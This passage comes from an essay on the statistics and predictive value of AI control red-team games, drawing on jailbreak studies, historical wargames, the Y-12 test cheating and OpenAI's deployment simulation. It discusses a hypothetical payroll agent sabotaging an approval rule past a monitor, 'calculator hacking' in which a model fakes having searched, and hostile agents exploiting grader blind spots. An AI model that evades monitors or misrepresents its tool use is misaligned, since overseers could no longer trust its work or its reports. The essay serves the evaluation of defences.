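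More runs of the same ten strategies would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.5, increasing the total from 300 runs to 3,000 raises the effective number of independent runs only from 19.4 to 19.9. If the red team instead divided its original 300 runs equally among 100 strategies, the effective number would be 150, and the quick approximation would give an upper limit of 2%. This limit applies only to the average success rate of strategies like the ones the red team tried, so an unusual, untried strategy could still succeed far more often.

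A different error arises when some attacks succeed and the firm reports only the most successful strategy's measured rate. Suppose ten strategies each have a true success rate of 5%. If each is run 30 times, some will do better than others by chance, and the highest measured rate will average about 12%. The firm can correct this by running that strategy again and reporting only the new runs, which takes little extra work.

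### One attempt or fifty

A defence that stops nearly every attempt may still lose to a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

*1 − (1 − 0.02)ᴷ*

which comes to about 64% for 50 attempts.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can fail without consequences. That is often true of jailbreaking, where a user can simply ask again, but a saboteur that fails may be caught. If the payroll firm undoes the damage after each catch and lets the agent carry on, an agent with a 4.5% chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If the firm withdraws the agent after the first catch, and nobody notices the attempts that came to nothing, the agent's chance of ever succeeding is at most 6%, the monitor's miss rate.

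The firm's response to an alarm can therefore matter more than a modest improvement in the monitor. The firm gets the lower figure only if it stops using that model for the work. If it shuts down one copy and starts another on the same jobs, the attacker can keep trying.

An average rate per attempt can also hide differences between jobs. If every job gives an attacker a 2% chance per attempt, an attacker that tries one job 50 times will succeed at least once 64% of the time. If one job in 50 is defenceless and the rest are perfectly safe, the average is still 2%, but an attacker that tries one randomly chosen job 50 times has only a 2% chance of ever succeeding.

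Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in an experiment on two older Llama models. They made 100 harmful requests and collected 49 answers to each one at various settings, including temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. As they raised the temperature, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20%, except at the highest settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers kept rising. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, and many of those requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

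Repetition alone can also make an attack look clever. Chouldechova and colleagues sent one of these models 160 plain requests, 50 times each, at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreaking methods on the same model with about 50 tries each; the best method reached 88%, and most reached less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but repeated tries may explain much of the jailbreaks' success. A control red team should likewise check that its cleverest attack succeeds more often than a plain instruction to misbehave, repeated the same number of times.

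### When two success rates are comparable

The payroll firm described earlier wanted to choose between two defences by their attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a badly matched comparison to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Adding more patients wouldn't help, because the two numbers measure different things.

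They recommend that testers start by writing a threat model that states exactly what counts as success, what range of goals the attackers might have, and what resources and knowledge the attackers have. Without a threat model, nobody can check whether two success rates meet the two conditions of comparable quantities and valid measurement.

The term "attack success rate" is ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that in jailbreaking studies it usually means the share of harmful goals that the attackers achieved, rather than the share of attacks that worked. The payroll red team had one goal, to remove the approval rule undetected, and achieved it nine times. Its success rate is 100% if counted by goals and 4.5% if counted by attempts. Both figures are correct, so two firms with identical defences could report very different rates if they counted differently.

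Kaur's example of confusion over what to count is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents described how far the trials depended on one another.

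The tasks labelled harmful also have to be harmful. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the success rate for 160 supposedly forbidden requests ranged from 31% to 52% without a jailbreak, depending on the model. Many of the requests were innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. A control game would have the same fault if its side tasks included harmless changes, which a good monitor should let through.

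Even a fair comparison needs many attempts. According to Kaur, testers need about 3,679 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the eight suites have between a 15% and 59% chance of detecting it. The payroll firm needs fewer attempts because its success rate is higher. If a new monitor halved that rate from 4.5% to 2.25%, the firm would need about 800 independent attempts against each monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 200 each, the chance is only about 35%, so the firm could easily discard a monitor that had halved the rate.

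Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, since it doesn't produce a measurement. A red team that wants to show the monitor can miss an attack may try 392 variations against one monitor and a single variation against another, and report whatever it finds. The exemption no longer applies once someone compares the two totals to decide which monitor is better.

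### Adding up different games

A large military organisation once tried to learn more from its wargames by combining them, giving more weight to results that appeared more often across games. Rubel thinks the idea had some potential but the organisation carried it out badly. Its system mainly recorded what senior experts said about the games rather than what happened in them. The same experts also tended to attend one game after another, so one person's favourite opinion could look like a repeated finding.

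Rubel illustrates a deeper objection with an invented example. Several littoral combat ships (small warships for coastal waters) sink in each of two games, and an analyst concludes that the type is vulnerable. One game did test how well the ships survive. The other was about how headquarters handle reports, and its umpires sank ships to give the headquarters something to report, so those losses are not evidence of the ships' vulnerability. An analyst counting missed attacks across two control games could make the same mistake if the referee in one of them had switched off the monitor to test the night staff.

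Combining the results of games can mislead, even if nobody imposed those results. In a hypothetical case, two teams test the same two monitors, one team using obvious attacks and the other subtle ones.

| Successful attacks | Monitor A | Monitor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game with obvious attacks | 1 of 100 (1%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Game with subtle attacks | 30 of 300 (10%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Both games together | 31 of 400 (7.8%) | 18 of 400 (4.5%) |

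Monitor A did better in both games, yet it looks much worse in the total because it faced most of the subtle attacks.

Published games about Taiwan pose the same problem on a larger scale. A review from CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation, collates games held between 2016 and 2023, whose results ranged from a swift Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure. It finds that the chances of a Taiwanese and American victory clearly declined over the period. The decline may be real, since China's forces grew in those years, but the studies had different objectives, and sponsors may also have begun asking harder questions. Even games from the same institution may not be suitable for combining. CSIS's *Lights Out?* ran 26 games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Adding them to the 24 invasion games would produce 50 results but no meaningful win rate, because stopping an invasion and enduring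 a blockade are different problems.

Rubel makes an exception for games designed to be analysed together. Control teams can meet that condition more easily than most wargamers because they can share the software. If two companies use the same test environment, harmful tasks, definition of success, number of tries and adjudicator, they can reasonably compare their results. They can also combine them, provided they keep the types of attack separate and account for attacks that both red teams tried. A shared environment isn't enough if one red team had a day and the other had a month.

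However, companies that share an environment also share its flaws. If five companies find that their monitors miss attacks hidden in long files, the cause may be that the shared environment cuts off long files before the monitors read them, in which case all five findings reflect the same artifact. If the companies found the same weakness in environments they had built separately, a shared artifact would be a less likely explanation. They still couldn't turn "five out of five" into a rate, but they would have a good reason to check how their own live monitors handle long files.

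## When game results can be checked against events

A company that checks its live monitor after a game learns whether one finding holds outside the game. Judging how far to trust games in general requires comparing many game results with what later happened. The comparison is fair only if the players made their forecasts without knowing the outcome, the failed forecasts are counted too, and the real event was of the kind the game represented. Few games have met all three conditions.

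### Role-play and real conflicts

In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its state-owned electricity generator. Contact Energy, a private rival, wanted to know how the new companies would behave, so it had its own executives play the new companies' managers in a series of simulated trading sessions. The executives ignored the results, which contradicted their beliefs about the market. A Contact manager later said that the role-play had "already foretold the future". *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) reports the case. It is weak evidence by itself, because a company whose role-play had been wrong would have had less reason to mention it.

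Green therefore compared methods on six real conflicts and counted every forecast. Each student in a role-play read a description of the dispute and of one person in it, then met the others in character and negotiated, usually for up to an hour. The group then matched its decision to one on a list of three to six. Other students and 21 game theorists, recruited by email, read the same material and picked the decision they thought most likely. The role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the students using their own judgement 28%. Choosing at random would have been right 27% of the time.

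The follow-up, which Green published in 2005, dropped one of the six conflicts and added three new ones.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and owners divide revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
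| Telephone company resists a takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers argue over a new steel plant | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play did best in every row of the table. The role-playing groups' most common decision matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common choice. Before seeing any results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts had typically expected the game theorists to be right 50% of the time and the role-plays 40%.

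The dropped conflict concerned a drug company's board deciding what to do about one of its products. No player represented the consumers it might harm, which was a reason to drop the conflict, since the method is meant for conflicts in which the parties respond to each other. Dropping it helps role-play in the comparison, because game theorists got it right 84% of the time and role-players 76%, but makes little difference to role-play's own score. With it included, the averages over all nine conflicts are about 63% for role-play and 37% for game theorists.

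A bigger weakness is that the 105 role-play forecasts in the table cover only eight conflicts. Groups working on the same conflict tend to reach similar answers, much as repeated runs of one attack tend to produce similar results. If we treat each conflict as a single trial, seven correct out of eight is consistent with a long-run accuracy rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. Green acknowledges that eight is a small sample and that nobody can show these conflicts are representative.

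The evidence is also less independent than it looks. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, and his colleagues had produced 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in the first paper. Armstrong then defended the study against its reviewers in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002). He also writes there that he had promised Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns. However, the role-plays that Green ran for the three new conflicts averaged 63%, almost exactly the earlier rate, so the result doesn't depend on Armstrong's data alone.

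Some reviewers complained that 21 game theorists were too few. Armstrong answers that they were judging how other people would behave, and that surveys of expert opinion need only five to 20 experts. This reply is reasonable, but Green concedes there is no evidence that the game theorists built formal models. The experiments therefore tested game theorists' forecasts rather than game theory itself. The comparison with chance matters more for judging games, and 62% against 28% is a large difference.

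The lists of decisions are harder to defend. For most of the conflicts, someone wrote the list after the dispute was over, so it was sure to contain something close to what had happened. A forecaster facing a live dispute might leave the real outcome off the list, just as a red team can miss an attack.

Even an inaccurate role-play can give a useful warning. Armstrong describes a royalty negotiation between a publisher and the institute behind the journal. People using unaided judgement gave a 12% chance that the contract would be cancelled, while 42% of role-plays ended that way. Both methods made an agreement the most likely outcome, but the contract was cancelled. A manager who looked only at the most common result would have missed the warning.

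These experiments are the most direct evidence that games with human players can predict real events. Forecasts were compared with real decisions that the players didn't know, and the failures were counted. But the experiments only predicted which decision people would reach in a dispute. A payroll firm might use the method to forecast whether a manager would overrule a reviewer who had stopped the wages, but it wouldn't learn how often an AI agent gets past the monitor.

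### The games before the Pacific war

The best-known success in wargaming is much harder to score. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) call the method's record "uneven". Their prime example of a success is the series of games that American naval officers played in the 1920s and 1930s. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later said the games had prepared the navy for everything Japan did except the kamikaze attacks.

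The games' warning against sending the fleet straight to the Philippines eventually affected strategy. Rubel (2014), in *Wargaming for Innovation*, says that planners used it to develop a step-by-step advance through the Marshalls, the Carolines and the Marianas, island groups that Japan held. According to a history that Rubel cites, supporters of the direct route, known as "thrusters", were dominant until the mid-1930s.

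In 1944 American forces advanced through the Marshalls and the Marianas and won. That shows that the slower strategy could work, but it doesn't show that the direct one would have failed, because the navy never tried it. The same problem arises whenever people act on a game's warning, because doing so prevents the event that would have tested it. If the payroll firm repairs its monitor after the game, nobody will learn whether an agent would have exploited the original flaw.

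Nimitz's remark has a different weakness. The college played the war with Japan many times and in many ways, which made it more likely that at least one game would resemble what happened. If each game had only a 5% chance of matching some later event, 50 games would have a 92% chance of producing at least one match. A match found afterwards is therefore weak evidence unless someone also counts the games that matched nothing.

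Counting can change the verdict completely. In this invented example, a college games 100 plans, and commanders later carry out all of them.

| | Plan failed in war | Plan worked in war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game warned of failure | 8 | 32 |
| Game gave no warning | 12 | 48 |

The games' warnings did not help predict which of the college's plans would fail, because 20% of plans failed whether or not a game had warned against them. The college can point to eight disasters that its games warned of, but these are only the cases where a warning was followed by failure. Judging the games also requires counting the plans that succeeded despite a warning, and those that failed or succeeded without one.

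Nobody has filled in those cells for the interwar games discussed here, and doing so would be hard because many of the gamed situations never arose. Rubel thinks the games were valuable but says they "did not, could not, predict what would happen". Perla and McGrady also praise them chiefly for training the commanders who won the war, which is a plausible benefit but a different one from prediction. They argue that an absorbing game gives players something close to real experience, which changes how they later make decisions. An inaccurate game could do this too, and Perla and McGrady accept that players may learn good or bad lessons.

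The naval games are much weaker evidence about how well games predict events than Green's experiments are. They show that repeated play can expose a flaw in a plan, and that an organisation can still prefer the plan for a decade or more afterwards.

### A rehearsed flood

In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran an exercise about an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, that sent water over the levees of New Orleans. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. Perla and McGrady use the exercise as their example of a failed game, because it did not seem to help FEMA respond effectively to Katrina.

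The exercise's designers put the flood into the scenario as a starting assumption, and experts had worried about such a flood for years. The exercise therefore did not predict Katrina, although people sometimes say it did. A control game likewise starts with an agent that attacks, so if a deployed agent attacks later, the game will not have predicted it.

The exercise did produce plans and estimates, but these were only partly right. The planners anticipated the kind of emergency Katrina caused but greatly overestimated the deaths. They expected more than 60,000, and Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, partly because far more residents left beforehand than the planners had assumed.

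FEMA's poor response shows that an organisation can rehearse a disaster and still be unready for it a year later. The exercise may have helped, since nobody knows how FEMA would have done without it, but someone has to turn the lessons into supplies, contracts and trained people. Likewise, even an accurate red-team game won't make the payroll firm safer if its managers read about the nine missed attacks and never pay for a better monitor.

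Sometimes a warning does lead to funding. According to a book that Perla and McGrady cite, President Clinton's concern about biological terrorism came more from a thriller, *The Cobra Event*, than from official sources. The White House also ran a wargame on the subject in March 1998, and after a special cabinet meeting in April he asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. His reaction doesn't show whether the money was well spent. A novel persuaded him at least as well as official briefings did, so a game's influence on its sponsor isn't evidence of its accuracy.

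### Y-12

None of these cases involved a defence that somebody later tried to get past. A closer case is the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons and where guards practise against mock attackers.

On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four mock attacks and won all four. The site manager was suspicious because a computer simulation had predicted that they would lose two. The Energy Department's Inspector General reported in January 2004 that two members of the guard force had seen the simulations of all four attacks shortly before the test. The Inspector General judged the results tainted and unreliable.

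Guards also told the investigators about cheating that went back to the 1980s. Managers had replaced weaker guards with well-prepared ones, and guards had learned which building the attackers would target. Both sides wore laser equipment that registered hits, and some guards had covered their sensors so they couldn't be "killed". The guards worked for Wackenhut, the contractor whose role on both sides of the nuclear-plant tests had worried the GAO.

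The manager noticed the problem because she could compare the result with a second forecast. The simulation could have been wrong, since the guards might have won some of those fights honestly, but the large disagreement between the two methods gave her a reason to look for a cause. A control team could do the same by writing down, before play starts, how many attacks it expects the monitor to catch. If the monitor catches far more, the team should check whether the people who wrote its instructions had seen records of the red team's attacks, or whether those records had ended up in its training data.

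Nine years later the site faced real intruders. Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans and splashed blood on its walls before a guard confronted them. The Inspector General's report that August described several failures. A camera that should have shown the activists had been broken for about six months. False alarms were so common that guards had grown used to them. Guards inside the building heard hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

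Before the 2012 break-in, federal officials had regarded Y-12 as one of the better-performing sites in the nuclear weapons complex. The break-in doesn't clearly show that good test results had wrongly predicted good security, because the site's reputation was not a recorded forecast and the tainted test was nine years old. The test had also measured a different skill, how well guards fight armed attackers. Guards who have put on laser equipment know that an attack is coming, whereas the guards in 2012 had to decide whether an alarm on an ordinary night was worth taking seriously.

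That difference matters for AI control. A game may measure how well a reviewer recognises an attack once she reads the record, while the live defence may fail because a log has stopped arriving or she has dismissed 500 false alarms that month. The 4.5% from the payroll game rests on the assumptions that the monitor is running and that the reviewer acts on every flag, and the equivalent assumptions proved false at Y-12.

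The cheating didn't end with the 2003 test. Weeks after the break-in, a federal inspector found a copy of a forthcoming written test for the guards, with the answers, in a patrol vehicle. Y-12 is therefore a weak test of prediction, since it offers only one real intrusion and no trustworthy forecast to compare it with. It is still the most useful of the historical cases for understanding how a tested defence can fail.

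### OpenAI forecasts its own models' behaviour

AI developers have an advantage over navies and nuclear sites because their models hold millions of conversations, which lets developers check a forecast about behaviour against many outcomes within weeks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method that uses this advantage to supplement red-teaming and targeted tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

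The researchers take real conversations that users had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about having used a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers grade the new model's real conversations the same way and compare the actual rate with the forecast.

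Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For three, they did the analysis after the results already existed. For the fourth, GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had changed the method after the model's release. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so readers can see which ones failed.

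The researchers had expected their simulation to beat a very simple rule that assumes each kind of misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last one. The simulation was closer than the rule for 11 of the 20 kinds, but it did no better on the overall measure. It was more useful when behaviour changed substantially, beating the rule for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

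It also forecast the direction of large changes well, getting 12 of 13 right for disallowed content across the releases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which it collects from conversations where earlier models went wrong, got seven of the same 13 right, about as many as guessing would.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about 100 times as common as others. Any method that separates the common kinds from the rare ones will produce a high correlation, including the simple rule.

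The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the users' messages now matched real use, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment, and most of the large errors remained. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

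This is the setting gap from the payroll game, and here someone has measured it against real use. The researchers had good reason to worry that a new model's users would ask for different things, but differences between the test and real machinery did more damage. That suggests focusing effort on the machinery.

The simulation largely avoided the common problem of models recognising that they are being tested. A model asked to tell tests from real use labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 99% of those in traditional tests. This makes it less likely that the new model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

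The same graders score the model before and after release, so the check can't reveal a mistake they make both times. If a grader catches only half of a model's deceptive replies, the measured rate will be half the true rate in both the simulation and real use, and the forecast will look accurate. This weakness matters for control because a hostile agent that hides its intentions well would exploit it.

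The other limit is that simulations can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but that works only if the old conversations include situations that could trigger the failure. A new tool may create situations that no earlier user could have been in. The long-task model whose internal use OpenAI paused failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

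This is stronger evidence about prediction than any of the historical cases, because it includes numerical forecasts, thousands of outcomes and published failures. But in these conversations nobody told the model to attack, and nobody was testing a safeguard. So accurately forecasting how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use doesn't show that anyone can forecast how often a defence fails under attack.

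### The comparison nobody has made

The October 2026 study by Olmo and colleagues concerns attacks on a defence. Its simulated evaluations predicted the results of executed tests fairly well, but those tests were staged stand-ins for deployment.

| Case | Did it count its misses? | What was the result checked against? | Was someone trying to beat a defence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green's role-plays | Yes | Real decisions | No |
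| Interwar naval games | No | A war fought with a different plan | Yes, though in a military campaign |
| Hurricane exercise | A single exercise | A real flood | No |
| Y-12 | No | A different kind of intrusion, nine years later | Yes |
| OpenAI's deployment simulation | Yes | Real conversations | No |
| Simulated control evaluations | Yes | Other staged attacks | Yes |

A direct test of control games would compare a game's forecast for a particular defence with a deployed model's real attempts to get past that defence, including the attempts that succeeded. No such comparison exists yet.

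Incident lists can't show whether a game's forecast was accurate, because they rarely come with a forecast for the same defence. They also tend to leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Suppose a deployed agent makes 100 attempts, the monitor catches 60, and the firm later happens to discover two of the other 40. From the 62 attempts it knows about, the firm would calculate a miss rate of two in 62, or about 3%. If its game had forecast 6%, the firm would conclude that the game was slightly pessimistic, even though the true miss rate was 40%.

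Reading a random sample of the jobs that the monitor cleared would avoid this bias, but it would take too long. If those 40 missed attacks lay among a million jobs, a reviewer who read 10,000 of them would expect to find fewer than one. Looking for the damage is easier. The payroll firm already has a short program that tests whether a large payment can go through with one approval. It could run that program every night on a secure copy of the live software and catch any agent that had removed the rule, even if the monitor had cleared the job. Such tests would find only the kinds of damage that somebody had thought to test for.

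There may also be too few real attempts to test a forecast. To rule out a success rate of 20% with 95% confidence, a firm would need to see 14 independent attempts fail in a row, or 29 to rule out 10%. Hardly any firm would let a model carry on that long. A firm would probably withdraw the model and change the defence after the first confirmed attack, leaving it with one event to check its forecast against.

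Companies could get round this by pooling their forecasts. Suppose 40 companies each published a game result that put the chance of a successful attack at 5%, and each then faced one real attempt. If the forecasts were right, about two attempts should succeed, and the chance of six or more succeeding would be only about 1.4%. Six or more successes would therefore be good evidence that the games had been too optimistic. The companies would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an attempt and report the first one whether or not it succeeded, because reporting only the attacks they stopped would make their defences look better than they were.

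The pooled result would still mix two possible errors, a red team that missed attacks and a game that misrepresented the live system. A deployed agent can choose when to attack, so it might succeed more often than the red team did even if the game represented every job correctly. To separate the two errors, the companies could replay each real attack in the original game. If the attack also succeeds there, the red team missed an attack that the game allowed. If it fails, the game probably differed from the live system in some way that mattered, although a single replay could also fail by chance.
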